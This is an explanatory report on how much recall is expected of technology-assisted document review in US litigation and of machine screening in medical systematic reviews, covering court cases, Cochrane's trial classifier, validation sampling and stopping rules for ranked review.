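Next comes the validation sample. It contains 400 documents that reviewers coded responsive, 400 that they coded non-responsive and 1,200 that nobody read. A lawyer who knows the case codes all 2,000 without knowing which group any document came from. The producing party scales each result up to the size of its group and calculates

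estimated recall = found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected + unread)

where each term is an estimated number of responsive documents. Take a collection of 500,000.

| Group | Size | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coded responsive | 50,000 | 400 | 360 | 45,000 |
| Coded non-responsive | 50,000 | 400 | 24 | 3,000 |
| Never read | 400,000 | 1,200 | 36 | 12,000 |

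Estimated recall is 45,000 out of 60,000, or 75%, so the review passes. If the lawyer had found 49 responsive documents in the sample of unread documents instead of 36, the estimate would have been just under 70% and the review would have failed. Each responsive document in that sample stands for 333 others, so a few borderline calls can decide the outcome. The agreement requires only the estimate, not the lower end of its margin of error, to reach 70%.

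If the estimate falls short, the producing party must review more documents and repeat the sampling. A party that believes it cannot reach the 70% minimum with reasonable and proportional effort may say so, and the two sides then negotiate other measures. If they can't agree, they go to the judge.

Under the agreement, a review that reaches 70% recall is "presumptively" valid, but recall alone does not decide whether it is complete. The parties must also look at what the review missed. The requesting party receives the recall calculation and the identification numbers of any sampled responsive documents that the review had rejected or never read. A review with 70% recall is probably good enough if those documents only repeat what the requesting party already has, but if one of them reveals an important meeting that nobody had mentioned, that party has a reason to ask for more even at 85%.

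Cigna, one of the insurers in the Zelis case, had signed a similar agreement in November 2024 for a Connecticut lawsuit and reused it for one in California, where the parties filed it as a *[Proposed] Stipulated Order Regarding Use of Technology Assisted Review* (2025). Under this agreement, 75% recall is presumptively reasonable, and a requesting party that disagrees has the burden of showing why. The requesting party also gets a table of all 1,750 documents in the sample, showing which group each came from. The Zelis parties, by contrast, need not reveal whether a reviewer rejected a missed document or nobody read it.

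The two agreements also calculate recall differently. Lawyers often hand over an email with all its attachments, so a responsive attachment can reach the other side even if a reviewer marked it non-responsive. Cigna's formula counts that attachment as found because the requesting party gets it, while Zelis's counts it as missed. The same review could therefore score higher under Cigna's formula, so Cigna's 75% is not necessarily stricter than Zelis's 70%.

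Both agreements measure recall only among the documents that matched the search terms, so end-to-end recall may be lower. The special master in *Diisocyanates* called it plainly unreasonable to calculate recall for the TAR stage alone unless the parties had agreed to it. The parties in the Zelis case did agree, and the requesting party's main protection is a promise to renegotiate the search terms if it becomes clear that the terms are missing responsive material.

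Courts disagree about whether a party may use keywords before TAR. According to The Sedona Conference, recent decisions tend to allow it. In the *Biomet* hip implant case (2013), the company had used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million before it applied TAR. The judge accepted that running TAR on everything might find more, but thought that testing this would cost Biomet a million dollars or more, which was out of proportion to the likely benefit. But a Michigan court said in *FCA v. Cummins* (2017) that TAR should come first.

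### What the requesting party may see

Requesting parties often want to know which software the other side used, how it trained the model, and which documents it excluded. Lawyers call such demands "discovery on discovery". Judges encourage openness but seldom order it unless the requesting party can point to a flaw in the production.

The *Biomet* plaintiffs asked for all the documents used to train the software, including the irrelevant ones. The judge said the court could not order the irrelevant ones disclosed because the rules allow discovery only of relevant material, but urged the company to reconsider. In *Entrata v. Yardi* (2018), the requesting party wanted the full method and results of its opponent's TAR process. It had waited until the last day of discovery to file its motion and could not name a specific gap in what it had received. The magistrate judge denied the motion, and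 the district judge agreed, adding that Rule 26(g) does not require lawyers to reveal how they collected and reviewed documents.

In *Kaye v. New York City Health and Hospitals* (2020), the defendants had volunteered the name of their software, their workflow and their validation method. The plaintiff also wanted the defendants' search terms and to know how they had culled the files. The judge refused because, much as in *Entrata*, a requesting party has no right at the outset to examine how its opponent produced the documents.

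*Winfield v. City of New York* (2017) went differently because the plaintiffs had examples to support their belief that the city's reviewers had marked too many documents non-responsive and so had trained the software badly. The judge privately read the city's account of its process, which the judge treated as protected attorney work product, and found that reviewers had miscoded five of 20 documents the city submitted. Those errors weren't enough to condemn a system trained on more than 7,000 documents, but the examples and the low rate of responsive documents suggested that human error might have left gaps. The judge ordered the city to give the plaintiffs random samples of its non-responsive, nonprivileged documents.

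The Sedona Conference also describes stricter orders against parties that had broken an agreement or lost documents. In the *Valsartan* case (2020), a drug company used TAR without giving the timely notice it had promised, and the judge let the plaintiffs pick 5,000 documents from its null set to inspect. In the *Santa Fe* tobacco case (2018), the defendants' software had failed to produce hundreds of thousands of potentially responsive documents. The defendants had agreed to answer questions about the failure under oath, and the judge required them to do so for three hours.

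Under the usual rule, the requesting party must show a gap in the production before it may look, yet the best evidence of a gap is in the files it cannot see. Other people often hold copies of the same emails, and these can point to a gap. In a 2022 case brought by chicken farmers, a company that was not being sued had produced few emails, while the defendants had produced many more emails to and from that company. The judge refused to make the company hand over everything that matched the search terms but ordered it to explain how it had culled its files. A requesting party with no such second source has to rely mainly on the validation sample.

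Government agencies can demand much more than private litigants. When the US Federal Trade Commission investigates a merger, its standard request requires a company that uses TAR to supply its recall, precision and confidence figures, and to let agency staff review statistically significant samples of the documents the software rejected. The Justice Department's antitrust division has similar terms. Private litigants usually have to negotiate for this kind of access or prove that something went wrong.

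### Keyword searches get the same test

Landow's lawyers complained in 2012 that their plan would prove far more than anyone had ever asked of keyword searches or manual review. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), a dispute over drug prices, a court applied the same kind of test to a keyword search. The parties had agreed on a keyword search but not on what should happen afterwards. The plaintiffs wanted the drug company to review a random sample of its null set, which the company said would cost too much.

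The judge saw no reason why a test that was normal for TAR could not apply to keywords, and then considered proportionality. The case raised important issues and could bankrupt a company. The defendants held most of the relevant information, had substantial resources, and had offered no evidence of what the sample would cost. The judge ordered a sample with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, and required the company to produce any responsive documents it found. The standard formula gives a sample of about 2,400 documents if one assumes nothing about how many are responsive. The margin applies to elusion, though, and the margin on recall could be much wider.

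If only TAR users had to test their null sets, a party worried about the results could avoid the test by choosing keywords, which may well find less. *Rockford* removes that incentive, but other judges have asked for less. In *Independent Living Center v. City of Los Angeles* (2014), the court said that the requesting party would have to pay half the cost of quality checks if it insisted on them. In *Jim Hawk v. Crossroad* (2022), the judge decided that further review was not worthwhile, partly because so few of the last 2,000 documents were relevant.

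By 2025, litigants often agreed that some validation was needed. The parties in the *Insulin Pricing* case agreed that they had to validate the TAR model and disputed only which documents the test should cover.

### The argument against a fixed target

Ahmadia and colleagues call it a misconception that a review is complete once recall reaches 75% or 80%. They argue that the right level depends on the case. A patent suit over core technical documents may deserve a higher target than a routine employment dispute. Recall also doesn't measure how many irrelevant documents a review collects. A review with 95% recall and 10% precision collects nine irrelevant documents for every responsive one.

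Their remaining objection, that recall is hard to measure, is the most damaging to a strict cut-off. In one of their examples, a collection of 500,000 documents contains about 10,000 responsive ones. The team samples 1,500 of the documents it rejected, finds ten responsive ones, and estimates recall at 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 83%. A judge who enforced a 70% minimum would fail this review even though its true recall might be 80%, and would pass one with an estimate of 72% even though its true recall might be 50%.

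Some judges have avoided specifying a recall percentage. In the *Uber* sexual assault litigation (2024), the judge required the company to disclose its recall but declined to specify one. The judge in the *Social Media Adolescent Addiction* case (2024) ordered each party to take "reasonable steps" to validate its review but did not define those steps.

Without a recall target agreed in advance, the producing party can look at its result and then argue that it is good enough. It controls the search and pays for it, so it has a strong incentive to call 62% recall reasonable. An agreed target makes this harder and gives the requesting party something to enforce without having to prove misconduct. Relativity's customers include producing parties, who benefit from a flexible standard, but that doesn't weaken the statistical point.

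Ahmadia and colleagues object to setting one number for every case. They want each legal team to write down its recall and precision targets, and the uncertainty it will accept, before the review begins. The Zelis and Cigna agreements already meet much of this objection because their targets are presumptive, so a party can miss the number for a good reason or reach it and still have to do more. The agreements do less about uncertainty. Cigna must calculate a confidence interval for the responsive documents in its unread group, but the agreement sets no limit on the interval's width.

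### Generative AI review

With generative AI, lawyers write a prompt describing what is responsive, and a language model generates a classification and an explanation for each document. Ahmadia and colleagues treat this as TAR 1.0 with a language model as the classifier, where revising the prompt replaces training. On that view, the legal question does not change, and a producing party still has to show by sampling that the results were reasonable.

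The article recommends testing before and after the full review. The team first tries the prompt on a small, varied set of documents and revises it until the model's answers match the lawyers'. It then measures recall and precision on a fresh random sample of about 1,000 documents, so that it can catch a poor prompt before paying to run the model on the whole collection. After the review, the team uses a second sample to check the production as a whole, including any changes that people made to the model's decisions. The person who writes the prompt should not see the test documents, and the team may need to test again if the prompt, the model or the collection changes. The model's explanations help people find mistakes, but the article warns that they may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

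Existing agreements may not cover review by a generative model that works from a prompt. The Zelis agreement in the *Joint Progress Report* defines TAR as supervised machine learning "based on coding decisions made by human reviewers", and its examples of TAR 2.0 software include no generative tools. A model that works from a prompt does not learn from coding decisions in that sense. An insurer that wanted to use one would have a hard time arguing that the agreement already allowed it, and would be safer negotiating new terms. The Cigna agreement is narrower, covering only TAR 2.0.

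Parties are likely to argue over disclosing prompts too. A prompt is much shorter than a training set and far easier for an opponent to check, because it sets out in plain words what the producing party counted as responsive. It is also a lawyer's written analysis of the case. If judges follow *Winfield*, which protected the city's account of how it trained its software and its reviewers, they may also protect prompts, leaving the requesting party with only the sample results.

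Generative AI may also make the 70% to 80% range harder to defend. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a Relativity study in which a generative system reached 96% recall and human reviewers about 55%. That is a vendor's result, and the Redgrave test shows how much such comparisons depend on who makes the final decisions. But Landow defended 75% recall in 2012 by comparing it with the 60% that people achieved. If a cheap tool could reliably find 95% of relevant documents, a requesting party could use the same kind of comparison to argue that 75% is no longer reasonable. In the summer of 2026, however, the lawyers in the Zelis case still agreed on 70%.

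## Recall targets in medical evidence screening

Medical researchers who let software screen records usually aim for 95% to 99% recall, well above the 70% to 80% that litigants accept. No organization has made a figure binding on the whole field. Moberg and Gornitzki (2025) note in *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier* that acceptable recall has no universal definition. Earlier researchers suggested 90% or 95% for search filters, and Cochrane, the world's largest producer of systematic reviews, chose 99% for software that identifies randomized trials.

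### Why reviewers aim higher than lawyers

Evidence in a lawsuit often overlaps, but each trial in a systematic review usually adds patients that no other trial covers. Because the review combines the trials' measurements, missing a trial usually means leaving those patients out of the result.

Thomas, McDonald and colleagues, who built the Cochrane software, give two further reasons in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* (2021). Policymakers and doctors act on reviews, so an error can affect people's lives. Drug regulators also use reviews, and someone may challenge a licensing decision in court, so a review must be correct and be seen to be correct. Readers therefore expect a review to contain all the relevant research.

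Cost also matters less in medical screening than in litigation. US judges weigh the expense of more searching against its likely benefit, whereas Cochrane's search specialists told Thomas and colleagues to put recall ahead of any saving in work. As in litigation, the target depends heavily on what the old method achieved. The search filter that Cochrane recommended for finding trials had reached 98.5% recall in an earlier test, so new software with 80% recall would have missed many more trials.

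### The 95% convention

The 95% figure became familiar through a measure for scoring software. *A semi-supervised approach using label propagation to support citation screening* describes how Aaron Cohen and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 reviews of drug treatments. They also introduced "work saved over sampling" at 95% recall, or WSS@95. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, a survey of the research, calls WSS@95 a key metric for screening automation.

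To calculate it, a researcher takes a finished review, finds the point in the software's ranking where 95% of the relevant records have appeared, and works out

WSS@95 = share of records still unread − 5%

The formula subtracts 5% because a person reading in random order would, on average, find 95% of the relevant records after reading 95% of the collection. Suppose a collection of 20,000 records contains 500 relevant ones, and the software ranks 475 of them in the first 6,000. The team can leave the other 14,000 records (70%) unread. Subtracting 5% gives a saving of 65% of the work compared with reading in random order.

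Researchers could compare two programs at any recall level, as long as they used the same one for both. But review teams now also use 95% as the point at which a live review may stop. For *Evidence on the ecological and physical effects of built structures*, a survey of research on coral reefs, four screeners worked down a ranked list until the software estimated that they had seen 95% of the relevant articles. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* reports that researchers have not agreed on how a live team should decide that it has reached its target.

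The usual defence of a 95% recall target is that human screeners also miss about 5% of relevant studies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used this threshold in a survey of health research on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Shirke, Radke and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Evidence Map for the Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Universe*, describe it as "comparable to human error rates".

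Whether that is true depends on how many people screen each record. A 95% threshold is higher than the recall of single screeners in Gartlehner's trial (86.6%) but lower than that of pairs (97.5%). The defence is also incomplete because the software's misses usually add to human misses rather than replace them. At the EPA, two people independently screened the records that the software ranked highest. If the ranking brought up 95% of the relevant records and the pair recognized 97.5% of those, the team would find 92.6% of all relevant records.

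Ranked screening was also only one stage of the EPA's process. The searches returned 152,205 records. Filters for human, animal and laboratory studies cut these to 48,238. A machine learning model and rules about chemical names then cut them to 6,682 before ranked screening began. The team used a random sample of 100 records to set the model's cut-off, aiming to keep 95% of the relevant records. Even if half of the sample were relevant, 90% and 95% recall would differ by only two or three records.

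Each stage can lose relevant records, so Shirke and colleagues ran a final model over records that earlier stages had set aside. The model returned 1,192 of them for people to screen.

*An evaluation of DistillerSR's machine learning-based prioritization tool for title/abstract screening* provides a better argument for 95%. Researchers replayed ten finished reviews and found that by the time the software had brought up 95% of the records that passed title and abstract screening, it had brought up every study the reviews finally included. People had rejected the remaining 5% at a later stage. Reaching 100% would have required much more screening (a median difference of 40.6%), and in seven of the ten reviews it would have meant screening over 90% of the records. So 95% recall at title and abstract screening can be enough to find every study that a review will include. However, the evidence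 comes from only ten reviews and one program, and the researchers knew the true recall throughout.

Some developers use a more demanding human comparison. Covidence, which sells screening software, says in *How we evaluate AI models for evidence synthesis* that it sets its middle threshold at the precision and recall of two independent reviewers who settle their disagreements. It also argues that a model's worst results matter more than its average results, because the cases it gets wrong may be the ones most likely to change a review's conclusions.

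### A classifier held to 99%

About 90% of Cochrane reviews aim to include only randomized controlled trials, in which patients are randomly assigned to treatments. Searches also return many studies of other kinds, often well over half of the results, and different review teams end up rejecting the same ones. Cochrane wanted software that would discard these studies once for all teams. A shared filter saves more work than a filter for a single review, but its mistakes affect every team that relies on it.

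Cochrane's search specialists set three conditions for adopting the classifier. It had to find at least 99% of trials, a higher threshold than Thomas and colleagues had used in earlier work. It had to show users how likely each record was to be a trial. And the developers had to check whether it would miss any studies in existing Cochrane reviews.

Thomas and colleagues trained the classifier on 280,620 records that Cochrane had retrieved from Embase, a medical database, between January 2014 and July 2016. Several volunteers from Cochrane Crowd, an online project, had judged each record, and they had identified 20,454 trials in total. These records were harder to classify than average because the search had left out obvious non-trials and the team had removed the obvious trials, which Embase's own indexing had identified.

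The classifier combines two support vector machines, an older kind of model that learns a boundary between two classes. One uses single words, word pairs and triplets, so it can give weight to the phrase "randomized controlled trial". The other uses only single words, and because trials were rare, the team repeated some of the trial records in its training data. In the team's earlier tests, neural networks were about as accurate at high recall but needed more computing power.

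Models like these give each record a score, and someone has to choose the threshold below which records are discarded. To set it, Thomas and colleagues used 49,025 records from Clinical Hedges, a project from 2000 and 2001 whose staff had checked the full text of every article and found 1,587 trials. They ranked the records by score and chose the threshold that kept 99% of the trials. Precision was about 8%, so people would have to read about twelve records for each trial they found, but the classifier still discarded 58% of the records.

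The final test used studies from 4,296 Cochrane reviews. The classifier found 43,783 of 44,007 trials, or 99.5%. The 224 it missed came from 178 reviews. In live use during 2018, it saved volunteers from checking 185,039 of 449,480 records.

The 99.5% figure excludes records that the classifier cannot classify well. About a quarter of the 58,283 studies included in the reviews had no record with both a title of at least 15 characters and an abstract of at least 400. Cochrane sends such records straight to people. When Thomas and colleagues ran the classifier on everything, recall fell to 94%, which they call unacceptably low. They treat 99.5% as the recall of the classifier and people combined, assuming that people recognize every trial among the short records. If people recognized 97.5% of them, recall over all 58,283 studies would be about 99.0%, just enough to meet the target.

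Thomas and colleagues also calculated recall by study rather than by article. Researchers often publish several articles about one trial, and the team counted a trial as lost only if the classifier rejected all of them. This is reasonable, because a reviewer who finds one article will normally learn that the trial exists. But it gives a higher recall than counting articles would if the classifier often rejected one article about a trial and kept another.

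### Why the developers used three sets of records

Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, ask whose medical knowledge is more trustworthy: a student who scored 95% on the final exam after seeing a leaked copy, or one who scored 68% without cheating. Testing a classifier on its own training records gives it the same advantage as the first student.

The threshold also needs to be tested on records that were not used to choose it. Thomas and colleagues picked the score that gave 99% recall on the Clinical Hedges records, so the classifier was bound to reach 99% there. Its recall could have fallen short on the Cochrane studies, which they had not used to choose the threshold.

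Many developers split one collection at random, train on one part and test on the other. This keeps the test records out of training, but both parts come from the same source and period. If Thomas and colleagues had only split their Embase records, they would have learned how well the classifier handled records from 2014 to 2016, but little about how it would handle a trial from 1985.

The classifier was much more likely to miss older reports. It had been trained on recent ones, and the way researchers write abstracts has changed. The CONSORT reporting guidelines now call for randomized trials to be identified as such in the title and for their methods to be described in the abstract. An older abstract may never mention that the study was randomized.

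The Clinical Hedges articles appeared only a few years after the first CONSORT guidelines, before most researchers followed them, so they were harder to recognize than recent articles. The team therefore probably had to set a lower threshold than recent records would have required, which may be why recall in the final test slightly exceeded the team's 99% target.

Although recall averages 99.5%, a team studying a new drug therefore has a lower risk of missing relevant studies than one studying a treatment from the 1970s. The classifier was also trained almost entirely on English-language records, so its recall in other languages could be lower.

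Few other fields could repeat this test. Thomas and colleagues say they were fortunate to have three large, independent and accurately labeled collections, and they doubt that many other study designs have anything similar. Even so, their final test contained only trials that reviewers had already found, so a trial that every earlier search had missed could not count against the classifier.

### The classifier against search filters

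Before searchers had classifiers, they found trials by adding a search filter, a fixed set of terms, to their database queries. Moberg and Gornitzki, who work at a Swedish health agency, compared the two methods on 1,103 trials from the agency's reports, using filters for the MEDLINE and Embase databases.

| Method | Trials found | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 1,099 | 99.64% |
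| MEDLINE filter alone | 1,089 | 98.73% |
| Embase filter alone | 1,086 | 98.46% |
| MEDLINE filter, then classifier | 1,086 | 98.46% |
| Embase filter, then classifier | 1,084 | 98.28% |

None of the four trials that the classifier missed mentioned a randomized design in its title or abstract. MEDLINE's indexers had labeled three of them as randomized trials, so the MEDLINE filter caught those. Thomas and colleagues had left such labels out of the classifier because Cochrane uses it mainly on new records, and indexers often add the labels months after publication.

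Moberg and Gornitzki also reran the searches for three of the agency's reports. The classifier and the filters kept every included study that the searches had found, but the classifier left an average of 34% more records to screen than the filters did. Using a filter and then the classifier cut the screening by more than half in two of the three cases, compared with using the filter alone. This combination also missed two or three more trials out of 1,103 than the filter alone.

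Moberg and Gornitzki call the combination a viable option, while the *Cochrane Handbook* advises that people should probably not combine the two. Because there is no agreed minimum recall, either choice is defensible. The comparison may also make the filters look better than they are, because about 80% of the test trials came from searches that had already used some kind of filter.

Small technical details also affected the results. One way of exporting records from MEDLINE put stray characters into some abstracts, which slightly lowered the classifier's recall. A team that relies on a published recall figure assumes that its own files are like those in the test.

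### Where the whole pipeline loses trials

The classifier is one stage of Cochrane's Evidence Pipeline. A central search collects records from medical databases, the classifier discards those unlikely to be trials, and volunteers check the rest. The trials they accept go into CENTRAL, a register that review teams can search.

Cochrane tested the entire pipeline on 650 references to trials from 2017 and 2018 that its reviews had included. Staff looked up the history of each reference and found that the pipeline had captured 634, or 97.5%. The reasons for the 16 misses make it possible to estimate the recall of each stage.

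| Stage | References reaching it | Lost | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database searches | 650 | 12 | 98.2% |
| Classifier | 638 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Volunteers | 637 | 3 | 99.5% |
| Whole pipeline | 650 | 16 | 97.5% |

(This simplifies the process slightly, because very short records skip the classifier.) Of the twelve counted here as search losses, six were in PubMed, a public database, but not in MEDLINE, its indexed part. The central search of Embase missed four. One came from a journal that neither MEDLINE nor Embase covers, and one did not enter Embase until 2019.

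A perfect classifier would have raised recall only from 97.5% to 97.7%, whereas better searches could have recovered up to twelve references. Yet the 99% requirement applies only to the classifier. Similarly, litigants who measure recall only after keyword culling don't count the relevant documents that culling removed. A developer who measures only one stage can spend years improving it while most of the losses happen earlier.

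Eight of the 16 missed references were their review's main or only publication about a trial, so the pipeline had probably missed those trials altogether. The review teams had found all 16 by other means, such as reference lists and contact with researchers, which make up for some failures in the central search. But a trial that both the pipeline and the review teams missed would not be among the 650, so true recall may be below 97.5%. A second check, covering 2019 to 2024, was under way when Cochrane reported these results.

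### The search for a common standard

Cochrane could test its classifier so thoroughly because the classifier does the same job for thousands of reviews. Newer AI tools can screen for any question a team gives them, and good results on one question may not carry over to another.

In June 2025 Cochrane opened a survey on how accurate reviews should be when people use AI. It was open to anyone interested in the subject, and 92 people responded. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, reports in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (2025) that respondents expected higher accuracy in screening for systematic reviews than for other kinds of review. They supported using AI as long as its errors did not affect a review's findings or conclusions. Their expectations for recall in screening varied widely. About a quarter expected less than 80% and about a quarter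 expected more than 95%, according to the quartiles that Gartlehner took from the survey in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*.

The survey collected opinions from a small group of volunteers, some of whom were unsure what precision and recall meant in the questions. It shows no consensus on a target, and it can't establish what the right one would be.

In November 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish reviews, issued joint rules for AI. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules, which include no minimum recall. Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigor or integrity of the review. They remain responsible for the result, and they must report any AI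 that makes or suggests judgments. Developers should publish their tests and describe their tools' limitations.

The four organizations ask authors to consider who will use the review and how much error those users could tolerate. In a rapid review, for instance, one person often screens the abstracts alone, and Flemyng and colleagues suggest that AI could act as a second reviewer and catch some of the studies that person misses. A tool might be useful in that role even if its recall were too low for it to screen alone, so there is good reason not to set one recall target for every use.

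The joint statement builds on the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, describes how RAISE developed from an online survey with 164 responses to a first version in September 2024 and three papers in 2025. The papers cover the duties of everyone involved, how to build and evaluate AI tools, and how to choose and use them. The third uses Cochrane's trial classifier as its worked example.

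The 2026 version places each use of AI in one of five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use", and Cochrane reproduces these categories. Thomas and Hair put AI screening in a middle category, "requires validation within the review". This means a team has to test the tool on its own review and judge its performance adequate, for example by showing that it is comparable to that of humans.

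Such a test may be too small to measure recall precisely. If two people screen 1,000 records without seeing the tool's decisions, and 2.5% of the records are relevant, the test contains only 25 relevant records. A tool that misses one of them has 96% recall and a tool that misses two has 92%, so the team could not reliably tell a tool with 95% recall from one with 99%. The two people may also be wrong about some of the 25, since human screeners make mistakes (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020, *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*).

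Flemyng acknowledges in *Right tool, right job* that reviewers still disagreed in June 2026 about how well a tool should perform and how certain they should be of its performance. Flemyng advises teams to set their own thresholds before they start, much as Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to do. For all tools based on large language models, the current RAISE advice is to "proceed with mitigations", which means checking the output or testing the tool within the review.

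### CESAR

*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for CESAR, a study in which Cochrane is testing AI tools in its own reviews. In about 15 updates of existing reviews, the researchers compare the traditional method, in which two people work independently, with AI-assisted and fully automated methods for abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. They also run each automated task ten times in one day to see whether a tool's recall stays the same.

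Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and kept five others in reserve. The researchers can drop a tool partway through the study and add another, as doctors did with treatments in some COVID-19 trials. Gerald Gartlehner, who leads the study, works for RTI International, among other institutions. Gartlehner reports no personal relationship with Nested Knowledge but discloses that RTI invested in the company in 2024.

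The researchers stop using a screening tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. Both thresholds come from the quartiles of the 2025 survey. The number of relevant studies can therefore matter as much as the tool's performance. A tool that finds 36 of 40 relevant studies has 90% recall and an interval that extends to about 96%, so it stays in the study. A tool that finds 360 of 400 has the same recall, but its interval extends only to about 93%, so the researchers drop it.

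A tool that stays in the study has therefore not been shown to reach 95%. The thresholds are a sensible way to avoid wasting review teams' time on bad tools, but the 80% threshold does not lower the standard for Cochrane reviews.

CESAR could eventually provide a better basis for a target than custom or a survey. The researchers plan to trace how each tool's errors affect the reviews' combined results and the reviewers' confidence in them. According to Gartlehner in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, this is the first attempt to measure such effects. The University for Continuing Education Krems lists the project's end date as November 30, 2026. Cochrane expected results late that year but had published none by early December.

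## When to stop reviewing

A team that has chosen a recall target has to judge when it has reached it, without knowing how many relevant documents remain unread. Some stopping rules are rules of thumb based on how reviews usually go. Others use a random sample to limit the chance of stopping too early. In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) call these certification rules and find that most earlier ones did not provide the guarantee claimed for them.

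### Rules of thumb

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of training rounds, records or working hours. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) point out in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that the team then knows its costs in advance, but the rule doesn't account for the recall target, how common the relevant documents are or how hard they are to recognize. One group of researchers did well by stopping after half the records, but Callaghan and Müller-Hansen note that the group already knew which records were relevant when it chose that cutoff.

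Many medical teams stop after a run of irrelevant records, often 50 or 200. A good ranking puts relevant records first, so a long run of irrelevant ones suggests that few relevant records are left. With a poor ranking, a run of 50 is very little evidence of that. In the earlier example, 500 of the 20,000 records belong in the review. A team reading them in random order would reach 50 irrelevant records in a row after about 100 records on average, having found two or three of the 500.

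Even when the ranking is good, a run of irrelevant records can be misleading. Relevant records often form clusters with different vocabulary, and the model may exhaust one cluster well before it finds the next. EPPI-Centre's *Stopping Criteria for Priority Screening*, a guide for users of the screening program EPPI-Reviewer, compares reaching a new cluster to finding a "new seam" to mine. When Callaghan and Müller-Hansen replayed 21 finished reviews, stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% of the work on average but missed a 95% recall target in 39% of the replays. Waiting for a longer run is safer, but a team cannot know in advance how long the run must be for its own review.

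Lawyers often watch the share of relevant documents in each batch instead, as the Zelis parties do with their limit of 10% to 15%. If one document in ten is relevant, the team has to read about ten to find the next one, so the rule limits the effort spent per relevant document, which fits the legal idea of proportionality well. But it does not measure how many relevant documents are left. In EDRM/Duke Law's example, where 10% of the collection is relevant, a random batch would meet a 10% limit about half the time. Where relevant documents are very rare, even a productive early batch may fall below the limit.

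Yang and colleagues tested a version that stopped at the first batch of 200 documents containing 20 or fewer relevant ones. For a 70% recall target, its cost averaged 13.7 times the minimum, because it usually stopped far too early and the calculation included the cost of completing the search with a poorly trained model. Waiting three more batches before stopping reduced the average to 5.2 times the minimum.

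Cormack and Grossman's knee method looks for a bend in the curve that plots relevant documents found against documents read. At each check, the software locates the sharpest bend so far and compares the slope before it with the slope after it:

slope ratio = (found before bend ÷ read before bend) ÷ ((found since bend + 1) ÷ read since bend)

Suppose a team finds 400 relevant documents in the first 2,000 and only 19 in the next 2,000. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.01, so the ratio is 20. A team may stop once it has read at least 1,000 documents and the ratio reaches 156 minus the number of relevant documents found, or 6 if it has found 150 or more. This team has found 419, so it needs a ratio of only 6 and can stop. A team that had found only 40 would need a ratio of 116, which makes the method very cautious when relevant documents are scarce.

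The method's inventors designed it for 70% recall and for their own ranking software. Sneyd and Stevenson (2019), in *Modelling Stopping Criteria for Search Results using Poisson Processes*, tested it on 33 rankings of the search results for 30 medical reviews. It reliably reached 70% recall, but with the original settings it left only 12.7% of the documents unread. Tuning raised this to 37.2%. The tuned version saved 71% of the reading on the five best rankings but only 6% on the five worst, and a team doing a live review does not know how good its ranking is.

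Under the "2399" rule, a team stops after reading 2399 + 1.2R documents, where R is the number of relevant documents it has found. The figure 2399 is the size of a sample that lawyers used to draw to estimate elusion, like the one the judge ordered in *Rockford*. The rule assumes that a fixed allowance for irrelevant documents, plus a little more for each relevant one, will be enough for any collection.

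The rule stops review too early in a large collection with many relevant documents. Suppose 20,000 of 200,000 documents are relevant, and half the documents the team reads are relevant. The team would stop after reading about 6,000 documents and finding about 3,000 relevant ones, which is 15% recall. In a collection of fewer than 2,399 documents, the rule never triggers a stop.

### Combining rules of thumb

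The SAFE procedure combines several of these rules so that no single one can end a review. Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, developed it with feedback from 26 specialists and users of screening software. The team first screens a random sample, for example 1% of the records, and uses it to estimate how many relevant records there are. It then reads down the ranking until it has met four conditions:

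- it has found every key paper that experts named in advance
- it has screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records
- it has screened at least 10% of the collection
- the last 50 or so records were all irrelevant

Next the team switches to a different kind of model, which may find records the first one ranked too low, and stops after another run of irrelevant records. Finally, someone rechecks the excluded records that look most relevant. Boetje and van de Schoot say the numbers are only examples.

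In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), two researchers screened a random 158 of 15,808 records and found eight relevant, which suggested about 800 in the whole collection. Before stopping, each then had to screen at least 1,600 records, find all the key ones and reach a run of 50 irrelevant records. But a sample with eight relevant records could easily come from a collection with anywhere from about 400 to 1,500. If there were 1,500, screening 1,600 records would barely be enough even with a nearly perfect ranking, and the decision to stop would have to depend mostly on the run of 50.

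Changing the model is probably the most useful part of SAFE, because it directly addresses the danger of missing a cluster. Using all four conditions together is surely safer than using any one alone, but how much safer is unclear. Boetje and van de Schoot did not compare SAFE with other rules, and meeting all the conditions does not establish any particular level of recall.

### Estimating the total first

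Another approach is to estimate the number of relevant documents from an initial random sample, then stop after finding the desired share of them. Lawyers call this the countdown method. Medical reviewers call the share of relevant records in the sample the baseline inclusion rate. In EPPI-Centre's example, a team screens 500 random records out of 5,000 and finds 20 relevant, so it expects about 200 in all.

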